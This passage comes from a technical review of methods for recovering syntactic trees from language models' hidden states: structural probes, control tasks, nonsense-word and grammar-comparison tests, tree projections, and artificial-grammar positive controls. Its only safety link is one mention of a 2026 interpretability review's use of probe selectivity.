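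They recommend that researchers either tune without labels, or use as few as possible and compare the result with a supervised parser trained on the same labels. The comparison gives an upper estimate of how much the labels contributed, and the actual contribution may be far smaller. Kim and colleagues, for example, had enough labelled trees to train a good parser, but used them only to choose one of a few hundred combinations.

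Shi and colleagues also found that vocabulary size, which researchers had rarely treated as a choice, affected every unsupervised parser they tested. Compound PCFG did much worse in their tests than in its developers' own, and the only major difference was that Shi and colleagues kept all 35,000 words in the vocabulary instead of the 10,000 most common.

### The structural probe

A probe uses labels to learn how to read the model. For Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, training looks for the matrix *B* that minimises

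Σₛ (1/|*s*|²) Σᵢ,ⱼ | *d*(*w*ᵢ, *w*ⱼ) − ‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖² |

where *d*(*w*ᵢ, *w*ⱼ) is the number of edges between two words in the reference tree, and |*s*| is the number of words in sentence *s*. Dividing by |*s*|² stops long sentences, which have many more pairs of words, from dominating.

Squared distances suit trees well. In *the old cat chased mice*, suppose each edge has its own coordinate:

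- *chased*: (0, 0, 0, 0)
- *cat*: (1, 0, 0, 0)
- *the*: (1, 1, 0, 0)
- *old*: (1, 0, 1, 0)
- *mice*: (0, 0, 0, 1)

*The* and *mice* differ by 1 in three coordinates, so their squared distance is 3, the number of edges between them. The squared distance also equals the number of edges for each of the other nine pairs.

Adding a fifth coordinate equal to three times the word's position in the sentence raises the squared distance between *the* and *cat* from 1 to 37, and between *the* and *old* from 2 to 11. The tree with the smallest total distance then links each word to the next. A matrix *B* that multiplies the fifth coordinate by zero recovers the correct tree. In this example, the vectors already contained the tree, and the labels were needed only to find which coordinate to ignore.

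In a real model such as BERT-large, each hidden state has 1,024 numbers, so a full *B* has about a million entries to learn. Hewitt and Manning found that *B* could compress each vector to 64 or 128 numbers without losing accuracy, which suggests that the tree takes up a small part of the hidden-state space.

They argued that such a simple probe can't "learn to parse". *B* transforms each word's vector separately and never combines two words, so it can't work out for itself that *cat* is the subject of *chased*. To test this, they trained the probe on other inputs with the same labelled trees:

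| Input to the probe | UUAS |
|---|---|
| Word vectors without context | 26.8 |
| Weighted averages of nearby word vectors | 51.7 |
| The same word vectors passed through a random layer | 59.8 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 |
| No probe: each word linked to the next | 48.9 |

The first three inputs use word vectors from ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks. When the vectors carry no context, the labels are almost useless, and the probe does worse than a chain linking each word to the next. Training adds 17.2 points in the best like-for-like comparison, which is between ELMo's first layer and the random layer. The random layer still beats the chain by 10.9 points, although Hewitt and Manning found that its trees were mostly chains with simple changes. Because untrained layers can score this well, *Finding Universal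 Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) included an untrained BERT when it applied the structural probe to 11 languages.

### Does a probe read structure or learn it?

Powerful probes can learn almost anything their input allows. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed measuring this by training the same probe on a task that has nothing to do with language. For dependency trees, each word in the vocabulary was randomly assigned to attach to itself, to the first word in the sentence, or to the last. If *cat* is assigned to the last word, it must attach to *mice* in *the old cat chased mice*. The model can't have learned these rules, so the probe has to memorise them word by word.

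The probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task is its selectivity. These are the results for three kinds of probe on ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Real dependency edges | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |
| Network with two hidden layers | 93.9% | 92.0% | 1.9 |

The bilinear probe scores each pair of words with a single matrix, so it is the closest of the three to the structural probe. The larger networks find more of the real edges, but they learn arbitrary rules just as well, so their extra accuracy may come from their extra capacity. Even the bilinear probe memorises a great deal. Randomly switching off some of its inputs during training cut its control accuracy to 73.7% and slightly improved its accuracy on real edges.

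Probes that predict parts of speech show the same trade-off. A linear probe had an accuracy of 97.2% and a selectivity of 26.0, while a probe with one hidden layer had an accuracy of 97.3% but a selectivity of only 4.5. The hidden-layer probe often labelled singular names ending in *s*, such as "Dataproducts", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suggest that it picked up separate clues for "plural" and "name" and combined them itself, which would mean that the error came from the probe rather than the model.

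Accuracy on the control task depends on the model as well as the probe, so the bilinear probe's selectivity of 6.6 doesn't mean that ELMo supplied only 6.6 of its 89 points. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes this objection after its own method, which has the language model produce the labels itself, reached 74.5% on a control task with random parts of speech. That result made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the study's other tests had suggested the opposite. If control accuracy came from the probe alone, the probe should learn the random task equally well from any hidden states.

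Selectivity is useful for comparing probes or layers, but it doesn't split a probe's score into a part supplied by the labels and a part supplied by the model. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, the same linear probe scored 75.7% on random parts of speech when it read the random layer above ELMo's word vectors, but 65.2% when it read ELMo's second layer. Its accuracy on real parts of speech was nearly identical, at 96.3% and 96.6%. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that individual words are harder to recognise in the trained layer, so the probe has to rely on something more general there.

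Hall Maudslay and colleagues question whether a probe is really different from a parser. When they compared the structural probe with a parser that had the same parameters, a reviewer objected that the parser is built to produce trees, so it can't reveal whether trees were in the model's representations "organically". They replied that the probe learns from the same trees, converted into distances, and that the main difference is what the researcher intends.

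A structural probe differs from a parser at least in practice. In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt shows trees in which the probe attaches *the* to a verb, and comments that a parser would never do that. A good parser would have learned from the labels that determiners go with nouns, and would correct the mistake. The probe is too limited to correct much, so it parses less accurately but is better for measuring what the hidden states encode. The labels still determine which trees the probe is trained to find, and a different matrix *B* might fit a different theory's trees from the same hidden states.

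Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, treats high selectivity as a sign that a model "genuinely encodes the target property", which is a little too strong given the objection above. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will help the model when copied into another run. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The paper adapts control tasks to test for this. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so position can't separate them. All 50 of the main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

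A similar control would suit syntax, where the obvious shortcut is to predict tree distance from how close two words are in the sentence. The investigator could shuffle the tree distances among word pairs that are equally far apart in the sentence. A probe that detects only closeness would do about as well on the shuffled distances as on the real ones.

### Separating the labels from the model

Kim and colleagues' experiment with a trained linear layer comes close to separating the two contributions. The layer learned from labelled trees to put the distances between neighbouring words in the right order, while XLNet's own weights, trained or random, stayed unchanged. These are the F1 scores:

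| | Fixed distance measure | Distance measure trained on labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random-weight XLNet | 19.6 | 41.2 |
| Trained XLNet | 40.1 | 58.0–65.1 |

The range covers XLNet's layers, with layer 1 giving the lowest score and layer 7 the highest. Labels alone add 21.6 points to the random network's score of 19.6, and XLNet's own training, without a trained measure, adds 20.5 points, for a score of 40.1. Adding both gains to 19.6 gives 61.7, which is within the range Kim and colleagues got by combining labels with the trained model. So the labels and the model contribute about equally here, and neither can replace the other. The split is approximate because the 40.1 comes from attention weights and the other three figures come from hidden states.

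The recall figures show what each contributes:

| | Noun phrases | Verb phrases | Prepositional phrases | Subordinate clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, fixed measure | 26% | 12% | 20% | 9% |
| Random weights, trained measure | 58% | 29% | 50% | 28% |
| Trained XLNet, fixed measure | 56% | 26% | 38% | 35% |
| Trained XLNet, trained measure (layer 7) | 82% | 67% | 78% | 61% |

Noun-phrase recall was good evidence of learned structure when no labels were used, because random networks and fixed trees recovered so few noun phrases. But with labels, a random network finds as many as the trained XLNet did without labels. A random network still gives each word a recognisable vector, so the linear layer could learn, for example, that a phrase rarely ends after *the*. Verb phrases are harder to find that way because their boundaries depend more on the rest of the sentence. When both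 networks use a trained measure, the trained network's largest lead over the random one is on verb phrases, at 38 points.

### Nonsense words

A probe could get many edges right without using syntax if the hidden states show which words are related in meaning. Cats often chase mice, so *cat*, *chased* and *mice* may have related vectors whatever order the words appear in. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this with sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". They replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in an English treebank with invented words that had the right endings, and left the reference trees unchanged. The cat sentence might become *the slarm plonk gribbed frints*.

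They trained the structural probe and the parser-like probe from the earlier comparison on normal sentences, then tested both on the nonsense sentences. The models were the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a retrained variant of BERT). All the scores fell, the parser-like probe's by an average of 15.4 UUAS points. BERT still scored 20.4 points above the best baseline, which used word vectors and positions without context.

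The structural probe's lead was much smaller. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored the probe by how well its distances correlated with those in the reference tree. Their baseline was the most typical tree for sentences of the same length, regardless of their words. BERT's lead over this baseline fell by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 did slightly worse than a chain linking each word to the next, scoring 0.580 to the chain's 0.584.

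So word meanings account for part of what these probes find. The results don't show how much syntax the models have, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't claim otherwise. A probe trained on normal sentences may have learned to use meaning because it was available, and might do better if it were also trained on nonsense. Testing this would have required more invented words. The models also weren't trained on these words, so the hidden states could be unusual for reasons unrelated to grammar.

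The strong baselines are also a reason for caution. Five words can form only 125 trees if links have no direction or label, and some of these are much more common than others, so a probe could score well by guessing typical shapes. With directions and the treebank's 36 labels, there are more than a billion possible trees. A probe that had to predict directions and labels too would be less able to score well this way.

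### Distance and nesting

Diego-Simón and colleagues looked more closely at which links probes miss. They trained the structural probe on 11,827 sentences from an English web treebank, using hidden states from Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. They also trained the Polar Probe, an extension that uses the angle between two words to predict the direction and type of the link between them.

They tested the probes on ordinary sentences from the same treebank and on 80,000 artificial ones with up to three levels of nesting. The artificial sentences came in three main types:

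- **Prepositional phrases:** *The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves.*
- **Centre embedding**, with clauses inside clauses: *The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves.*
- **Right branching**, where each new clause comes at the end: *The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves.*

Some simpler sentences put adverbs between subject and verb, as in *The mouse quickly and silently moves*. This lengthens the gap without adding another noun that could be the subject.

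On ordinary sentences, accuracy fell as the linked words got further apart and as the link got deeper in the tree. At a depth of ten, the probes did no better than the raw distances between hidden states. Distance and depth also mattered most in a separate classifier trained to predict which links the Polar Probe would find. The predictability of the words made little difference.

The artificial sentences clearly show the preference for nearby words. When adverbs stretched the gap between subject and verb to three words, accuracy fell by about 40 percentage points. A single prepositional phrase was enough to cause errors. In *The mouse by the cat moves*, the probes tended to link *moves* to both *mouse* and *cat*, and wrong trees outnumbered correct ones. This error was more common when the nouns were both singular or both plural, and when the verb didn't agree with its subject. It was less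 common with BERT-large, in which each position can draw on the whole sentence. That may be why Hewitt's examples from BERT-large looked better, with subjects and verbs staying close even when several other nouns came between them.

More nesting made the probes less accurate even when distance stayed the same. In centre-embedded sentences, the innermost subject and verb are always next to each other, but the probes found that link less often as the number of levels grew. Distance still seems to matter more than depth. Within one such sentence, the probes did best on the innermost clause, even though it is the deepest, because the outer subjects are so far from their verbs.

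These failures don't show that the models lack the structure. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that most links in the training sentences join neighbouring words, so training on these labels may have biased the probe towards short links. The models might also encode syntax imperfectly, or in a form that a linear probe distorts. Training the probe on sentences with more long and deeply nested links would help to tell these explanations apart.

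Overall, the probes still found links far more accurately than the raw distances or a baseline that used only word positions. The labels helped the probes find information that the raw distances obscure, even if they also introduced a bias.

The small effect of predictability here is somewhat at odds with the large drop with nonsense words. This may be because a surprising word is still familiar. *Colourless green ideas* is an unlikely phrase, but *green* appears before adjectives and nouns many times in the model's training data, whereas *slarm* never appears.

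*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* confirms the effect of distance in five models and adds another factor, the variety of words that can be the head of a relation. Its measure of variety counts similar words as partly the same. Each time this variety doubled, the share of edges that the probe recovered fell by about 8 percentage points, after allowing for distance. Distance and variety together accounted for 74% of the variation between relations in BERT-base. The study takes the effect of variety as a sign that models have trouble representing a relation independently of the words in it. The difficulty could also lie in the probe, since a single matrix has to work for every head word.

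Two of its other comparisons are more informative about the models, because the labels and the kind of probe stay the same. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, scored 3 points below the much smaller BERT-base, so trees aren't necessarily easier to read out of a larger model. The patterns disappeared in a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with shuffled words. If the labels alone had produced them, they should have appeared there too.

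### What an untrained tree and a trained probe can each show

A tree built with a fixed measure is the more direct evidence. If it beats the relevant baselines, the structure must be prominent enough in the raw numbers to show up without training, since choosing a layer and head adds only a few bits of information, which can't account for the structure. This supports the claim of recovery without training, as long as the investigator chose the layer and head without using the test sentences and accounted for how many were tried.

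We can conclude little from a poor tree. XLNet scored 40.1 with a fixed measure and up to 65.1 with a trained one, so stopping at the fixed measure would have missed much of what its hidden states contain. Stopping at the raw distances in Mistral and Llama would have had the same result.

A trained probe is more sensitive, so it is better at finding structure that overlaps with other information in the model's internals. It can also test narrower claims, such as whether a model encodes the link between a subject and a verb ten words later. But a high score supports only the claim that this kind of probe can decode the tree when trained with these labels. To attribute the structure to the model, the investigator needs to train the same probe on a random network with the same labels, and to test on sentences where relying on word proximity and meaning would produce the wrong tree. A low score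 is evidence only against structure in a form the probe can decode, and only if the probe's training sentences included enough examples of that structure.

Training the probe on fewer labels is a compromise that works better for some properties than for others. When Hewitt and Liang cut the number of training sentences, probes for parts of speech became more selective and stayed accurate, while probes for dependency edges lost much of their accuracy. Reading dependency edges from hidden states with a trained probe takes many more labelled trees than the ten that may be enough to tune a parser.

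## Can tree structure be tested without choosing a grammar in advance?

A low score against a reference tree can mean that the model lacks tree structure, or that it has structure the annotators didn't use. The second possibility may explain the lower scores Mareček and Rosa reported for English. Their extracted trees looked similar in English, German and French, and resembled the flatter German and French reference trees more than the right-branching English ones. But Mareček and Rosa can't rule out real differences between the encoders, since two French encoders also scored differently from each other.

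One way to tell the two explanations apart is to check whether the mismatches follow some other grammar. Buder-Gröndahl did this for the trees that Wu and colleagues got from BERT, reasoning that their method aimed to uncover BERT's own syntax, which may differ from any linguist's. Some mismatches do look systematic. In "browse at the morning market", Universal Dependencies attaches "market" to "browse", while the BERT tree attaches it to "at", as some other annotation schemes would. But this happens reliably only when the phrase modifies the main verb. Mismatches involving determiners are harder to explain by another grammar. Some linguists treat "a" as the head of "a time", which would make "time" depend on "a". In "there was a time", the BERT tree attaches both words to the verb, which fits neither that analysis nor Universal Dependencies.

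A check like this can only find grammars that someone has already written down.

### The same models under two grammars

*Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020) measures how much the choice of grammar matters by scoring the same models under two grammars. Universal Dependencies (UD) links content words directly. In *the old cat has chased mice from the barn*, it attaches *barn* to *chased* and treats *has* and *from* as minor dependents. Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) gives function words a larger role, so *chased* depends on *has*, and *barn* depends on *from*. The SUD treebanks are converted from the UD ones and contain the same sentences.

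They trained the structural probe on multilingual BERT and on ELMo models for 13 languages. A second probe predicted each word's depth in the tree, which gives every link a direction. At BERT's seventh layer, the probe attached an average of 3 percentage points more words correctly under UD, and the advantage rose to 4 points with a weighted average of all layers. For Italian and Japanese, it was 10 points or more at the best layers. For Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish, the probe did worse under UD, mostly in the early and late layers.

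The probe's preference for UD was related to tree height. The longest path from the root averages 5.9 edges in SUD trees and 4.2 in UD trees, and a single matrix may fit short trees better than tall ones. SUD trees aren't harder to parse in general, since a fully trained parser scored 89.6 on them and 89.9 on UD trees, but that parser is much more powerful than the probe and wouldn't reveal such a limitation. Cutting every treebank to the size of the smallest barely changed the preference. The result is therefore weak evidence that BERT follows one grammar over the other, though it is good evidence that a decision about prepositions and auxiliaries can change a probe's score by 10 points.

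### Different theories, same dependency tree

Two studies exploit this dependence on annotation by using pairs of sentences that have the same dependency tree but different trees in another syntactic theory. If a probe trained only on dependency distances produces different outputs for the two sentences, the hidden states must contain information that the dependency trees leave out.

*Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models* (Kennedy, 2025) compared sentences like *They seemed to annoy him* and *They wanted to annoy him*. Generative syntax, the tradition Noam Chomsky founded, gives them different trees, in which many nodes match no spoken word. One reason is that English allows *It seems John annoys his brother* but not *It wants John annoys his brother*. On the standard analysis, *wanted* takes a larger clause as its complement than *seemed* does, which puts *they* further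 from the words of that clause in the tree.

Kennedy generated 33,120 sentences with six verbs of each type and ran them through eight models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. These are the average distances that the probes predicted:

| Word pair | Edges in the dependency tree | Verbs like *seemed* | Verbs like *wanted* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *they*–*annoy* | 2 | 1.82 | 2.04 |
| *they*–*to* | 3 | 2.74 | 2.86 |
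| *they*–*him* | 3 | 2.76 | 2.98 |
| *annoy*–*him* | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The first three distances are longer after *wanted*, as the theory predicts. The last pair lies inside the smaller clause, so its distance should not change, and it doesn't. This control shows that the probe doesn't just lengthen every distance after *wanted*.

The pattern is less consistent in individual models. The *they*–*annoy* and *they*–*him* differences were significant in seven of the eight models, but the *they*–*to* difference was significant in only two. The theory predicts that difference in all eight, because *to* is also inside the larger clause. Kennedy suggests that *to* may have too little meaning for the structure to show up in its vector.

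That suggestion points to a rival explanation, that the probe picks up meaning. The subject of *wanted* has two roles, as the one who wants and the one who would annoy, whereas *seemed* gives its subject no role of its own. GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 read from left to right, so *they* has the same vector in both sentences because the verb comes later. The whole difference must therefore come from how *seemed* or *wanted* changed the vectors of the words after it, and those changes could reflect the verb's meaning as easily as its grammar. The two groups have no verb in common, so no comparison holds the verb fixed. Kennedy accepts that the extra role could explain the result, but argues that syntax and meaning are hard to separate in any case.

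### The phase experiment

Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, went further in excluding rivals. They tested phase theory, a later part of Chomsky's work, in which the grammar builds a sentence in chunks called phases and closes off each one when it is complete. In *What did she see him eat?*, *what* starts out as the object of *eat* and moves to the front. The number of phase boundaries it crosses depends on the kind of clause it leaves:

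| Question | Boundaries crossed | Predicted *what*–*him* distance | Predicted *him*–*eat* distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What did she see him eat?* | 1 | baseline | baseline |
| *What did she expect him to eat?* | 2 | longer | longer |
| *What did she think he ate?* | 3 | longest | shorter |

The dependency distances are the same in all three questions, two edges for *what*–*him* and one for *him*–*eat*. Chen and Chin built 1,000 such triples and tested 13 decoders from four model families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In every model, the probe's *what*–*him* distance was longest in the question with *think*. The more surprising prediction also held at most layers of every model, with the probe placing *him* and *eat* further apart than the baseline after *expect*, and *he* and *ate* closer together after *think*. The changes were modest, about 5 to 20% of the baseline distance.

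Word distance explains only half of this. After *expect*, *to* stands between *him* and *eat*, and Diego-Simón and colleagues showed that such probes rely heavily on word distance. But *he ate* and *him eat* are both pairs of neighbouring words, so word distance can't explain why one pair is closer than the other. A general tendency for more structure to mean longer distances can't explain this either, for the same reason.

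Chen and Chin also claim to have ruled out the meaning of the main verb as an explanation. They reran the comparison with *expect* in both kinds of clause, as in *What did she expect he ate?* and *What did she expect him to eat?* The distance between the embedded subject and verb was longer in the second question in all 13 models, but word distance also predicts this because of the extra *to*. Word distance couldn't explain why *he* and *ate* were closer than the baseline, but with *expect* they were closer in only nine models. In the other four, they were slightly further apart. The control therefore rules out verb meaning as the reason the distance is longer in the second question, but not as the reason *he* and *ate* were closer than the baseline.

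*He ate* also differs from *him eat* in its word forms, since *he* is a subject form and *ate* has a tense. To rule out word forms as the explanation, Chen and Chin took a question with *expect* and replaced the model's hidden state at that word with one from a verb like *think*, leaving the question's wording unchanged. If the model now treats the clause as one that follows *think*, *what* and *him* should move apart, and *him* and *eat* should move closer together. The reverse swap should do the opposite. Eight of the 13 models showed all four predicted changes, and three more showed both changes for one direction of the swap. Swapping verbs of the same type, such as *think* for *say*, had smaller effects with no consistent direction.

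This is the best evidence in either study, because the words of the clause stay the same and so can't produce the change. But verbs that take the same kind of clause also share some meaning, and the test doesn't separate the two. *Think*, *say* and *know* describe thought or speech, while *want*, *allow* and *need* fit that description less well. The five incomplete results also limit the evidence. In Qwen3-4B, for example, *him* and *eat* moved apart when they should have moved together, and Chen and Chin suspect that this model's original result came more from surface features than from phases.

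The match with phase theory also depends on Chen and Chin's added assumption that words inside the same completed phase have more similar vectors. The theory itself describes the steps by which a grammar builds sentences and makes no claim about distances between vectors. Under their assumption, one phase boundary in *he ate* should make the two words' vectors less similar, and a larger phase that contains both words should make them more similar. The theory doesn't predict which effect is stronger, so Chen and Chin had to infer this from the observed decrease. They call their explanation "one possible account". They also leave open whether the models' behaviour depends on this structure, and they report no baseline with random weights.

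Both studies show that a dependency tree can leave out distinctions that a model's hidden states contain. They still need a grammar, because a theory supplies every prediction.

### Searching for the tree that fits the model

Murty and colleagues' method, tree projection, doesn't require choosing a grammar in advance. It relies only on the fact that in any bottom-up system, a phrase's vector doesn't depend on the words around it. The method looks for the binary tree whose phrases come closest to having this property.

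For each stretch of words *p* in a sentence, the method computes two vectors:

- *v*ₚ is the sum of the final hidden states of the words in *p*, with the whole sentence visible.
- *u*ₚ is the same sum when the words in *p* can't attend to anything outside *p*.

The gap between them is the cosine distance

*d*(*v*ₚ, *u*ₚ) = 1 − (*v*ₚ · *u*ₚ) / (‖*v*ₚ‖ ‖*u*ₚ‖)

A gap of zero means the two vectors point the same way, so the surrounding words don't change the direction of the phrase's vector. The tree projection is the tree with the smallest sum of gaps across all its phrases.

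Here are some invented gaps for *the old cat chased mice*:

| Stretch of words | Gap |
|---|---|
| the old | 0.30 |
| old cat | 0.10 |
| cat chased | 0.40 |
| chased mice | 0.10 |
| the old cat | 0.05 |
| old cat chased | 0.40 |
| cat chased mice | 0.30 |
| the old cat chased | 0.35 |
| old cat chased mice | 0.25 |

The gaps in the tree ((the (old cat)) (chased mice)) sum to 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.25, the lowest total of the 14 binary trees. The total for the right-branching tree is 0.25 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.65. Single words have gaps too, but every tree contains all five words, so they don't affect the comparison. The whole sentence has no outside context, so its gap is zero.

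A low cost alone doesn't make a model tree-like. If a model ignored context altogether, every gap would be zero and every tree would fit perfectly. Murty and colleagues therefore subtract the cost of the best tree from the average cost of a random one:

tree score = average cost of a random tree − cost of the best tree

The 14 trees in the example average 0.75, so the tree score is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. The model that ignores context scores zero. The score has no fixed maximum, which makes it harder to compare across models. Doubling every gap would double the score to 1.00 without changing which tree fits best, so a model can also raise its score by becoming more sensitive to context in general.

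### The theorem and its assumption

Murty and colleagues prove a link between these costs and actual tree-structured networks. Suppose a network *g* builds a vector for every phrase from the vectors of its parts. Its error is the total distance between its phrase vectors and the Transformer's, summed over all phrases and sentences. The theorem is that

lowest possible error ≤ Σₛ (cost of the best tree for sentence *s*)

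where the left side allows any tree-structured network and any choice of trees.

The proof relies on *u*ₚ depending only on the words in *p*, which means a large enough tree-structured network could output exactly *u*ₚ for every phrase in the data. That network's error equals the right side, and the best network can't do worse. A low total therefore guarantees that a good tree-structured approximation exists, without anyone having to train it. A high total doesn't rule one out, because another network might fit better. The guarantee covers only the sentences in the data, since the network in the proof could have memorised their phrases.

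The two sides are equal if *u*ₚ is the best single stand-in for the phrase's vectors across all the sentences that contain it. For cosine distance, this means *u*ₚ points in the average direction of those vectors. When this holds, the search finds the best tree exactly. Murty and colleagues measured the distance between *u*ₚ and the true best stand-in, and it fell below 0.05 on two of their three datasets.

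### What the trained encoders showed

They trained small Transformers from scratch on three tasks:

- **COGS:** about 24,000 sentences from an artificial grammar, such as "A cookie was blessed", which the model translates into logical formulas.
- **M-PCFGSET:** nested commands for reversing, repeating and interleaving lists, which the model has to carry out.
- **GeoQuery:** 434 training questions about US geography, which the model translates into database queries.

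The encoders had two, four or six layers. Murty and colleagues left out the six-layer encoder on GeoQuery because it failed to generalise. Of the remaining eight encoders, all except the four-layer one on GeoQuery became more tree-like during training. On COGS and M-PCFGSET, the best-fitting trees also moved closer to the reference trees.

The final match was less impressive. These are the bracketing F1 scores, using the point in training with the best match:

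| | COGS | M-PCFGSET | GeoQuery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree projections | 75.6 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
| Random trees | 44.9 | 26.8 | 41.0 |
| Left-branching trees | 30.2 | 17.9 | 26.0 |
| Right-branching trees | 75.2 | 58.1 | 69.7 |

Tree projections beat right-branching trees only on COGS, by 0.4 points. On GeoQuery they scored 7 points above random trees and almost 22 below right-branching ones. A low match with reference trees weakens any claim that these encoders learned the grammar linguists would assign, but it doesn't count against the tree score, which needs no reference tree.

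Murty and colleagues then tested whether the trees describe how information moves between words. They added a little noise to one word's input vector and measured how much another word's final vector changed. In six of the eight models, noise in a word from the same phrase had a larger effect than noise in an equally distant word outside it. Phrases from random trees showed no such difference. The search had already picked phrases that depend little on outside words, so this result mostly confirms that the method works as intended. The test also measures only changes in vectors, not whether the model's answers depend on them.

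The evidence linking tree structure to behaviour is correlational. Murty and colleagues trained four-layer encoders on COGS and GeoQuery from five random starting points, saved each model at many stages of training, and tested the saved versions on new combinations of familiar words and structures. The tree score and the match with the reference trees each predicted accuracy on these combinations better than accuracy on ordinary test sentences did. They left M-PCFGSET out of this comparison because ordinary accuracy already predicted accuracy on new combinations perfectly.

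Many things improve together during training, so this correlation may partly reflect training time. That seems less likely on GeoQuery, where the four-layer encoder's tree score did not rise steadily. Still, measurements from successive stages of five training runs are far from independent, and nobody changed how tree-like a model was to see whether its accuracy would change too.

The experiment with masked words is the most relevant to language models, and its results were largely negative. Murty and colleagues trained encoders on COGS and GeoQuery to fill in blanks, as BERT does, without formulas or queries as targets. The match with the reference trees did not improve in any of the five models. The tree score rose in three models according to the paper's text, but in two according to a figure caption. They attribute the weak results to the small amount of data. Another possibility is that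 the structure in the other experiments came partly from the targets, since logical formulas and database queries are nested.

### How free of grammar is the method?

Murty and colleagues let the words in *p* attend to the whole sentence up to a threshold layer, and block outside context only after that. They choose the threshold by how well the resulting trees match the reference trees. Since there are at most six layers to choose from, this adds only about three bits of information from the labels. The more serious problem is that if the threshold is above zero, the theorem's proof doesn't strictly apply, because *u*ₚ contains some outside context and no longer depends only on the phrase.

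The search is also approximate, because the experiments used a greedy algorithm even though an exact one could find the optimal tree in a reasonable time. The random comparison is simplified too, since it compares each chosen cut with one random cut of the same stretch.

Independence from context is also only one sign of composition. A model could pass the test by storing [the old cat] as a memorised chunk, or by adding up its words without regard to order. A model that composes well can also fail the test, because the meaning of a phrase often depends on context. For example, *the old bat* should have different vectors for the animal and the sports equipment, and the rest of the sentence determines which is right. Murty and colleagues mention ambiguous words, pronouns and idioms as such cases.

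### Later models

In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) applied the tree score to small language models with 2 to 10 layers. The tasks included turning statements into questions, and the training sentences fit both a rule based on word order and one based on hierarchy. Models trained long after they had mastered ordinary test sentences often switched to the hierarchical rule. Average accuracy on sentences where the two rules give different answers reached 80%, on tasks where earlier studies had reported accuracies below 20%. Models of medium depth did best, and very shallow or very deep ones usually failed.

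The tree score was highest at the depth that generalised best. Weight size and how narrowly attention was focused rose at every depth, so neither identified the successful one. All the models learned trees close to the reference trees, including those that never generalised, but the computation of the successful models fitted a tree more closely. This supports measuring how well the computation fits a tree separately from how well that tree matches the reference, although the comparison covers only three depths on each of two tasks.

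Published applications of tree projections appear to have stayed with small models. One obstacle to scaling up is that the method needs a separate masked run for every stretch of words. Another is left-to-right attention. When [the old], [the old cat] and [the old cat chased] start a sentence, no words come before them, and in a decoder later words can't affect them. Their gaps would be zero whatever the model had learned. The left-branching tree consists of exactly these stretches, so the original method would favour left-branching trees in any decoder unless the investigator corrected for this.

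The behavioural method of Liu and colleagues, which builds trees from a model's deletions, is easier to apply to large models and needs a reference tree only when the result is compared with a treebank. GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1 and Llama 3 gave results generally similar to ChatGPT's in the deletion task. Some of the study's other findings depend on a grammar. After seeing an example with a noun phrase deleted, both people and ChatGPT tended to delete phrases like "for the future" in English, but leaned slightly towards noun phrases like "the future" in Chinese. Liu and colleagues describe this as a difference between two rules, one that matches the category of the deleted phrase and one that matches the category of the phrase around it, and they take those categories from the treebanks.

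## Can the methods recover a grammar that is known to be there?

Murty and colleagues trained encoders on nested list commands. An artificial grammar had generated the commands, so the reference trees were certainly correct. Tree projections matched those trees less well than right-branching trees did. The low score could still mean either that the encoders had not learned the reference trees or that the method had failed to detect them.

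In a positive control, the investigator runs the method on a system known to have the structure and checks whether the method finds it. If it doesn't, its failures on other models are weak evidence that those models lack the structure. Running the method on networks with random weights serves as a negative control, which checks whether the method finds trees where there are none.

The usual positive control starts with a context-free grammar, a set of rules that each replace one symbol with a sequence of symbols, such as "a sentence becomes a noun phrase and a verb phrase." In a probabilistic grammar, each rule also has a probability. A program can generate any amount of text by applying the rules at random, and record the tree for each sentence. Training a model on that text doesn't guarantee that it learns the grammar, but the investigator can check. *Transparency at the Source* (2023)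 points out that a known grammar gives the true probability of every sentence, and therefore the best prediction score any model could reach.

### Long strings from a difficult grammar

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, deliberately designed grammars that are hard to parse. Each string starts as a single root symbol. In each of six rounds, every symbol is replaced by two or three symbols from the level below, which produces a string of 1s, 2s and 3s up to 729 digits long. In one grammar, the symbol 9 can become 121, 33 or 11, and 8 can become 311, 12 or 331. The digits 121 may therefore be a complete 9, or an 8 followed by the start of another symbol, and a parser needs the wider context to tell which.

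They trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 to predict the next digit. Given the first 50 digits of a string, the models usually completed it correctly. They could not have memorised all the strings, because the hardest grammar probably generates more than 10⁸⁰ of them.

A linear probe then had to name the symbol above each digit at every level of the tree. It could combine hidden states from the whole string, but only with weights that depended on position. These are its accuracies on the hardest grammar, in percent:

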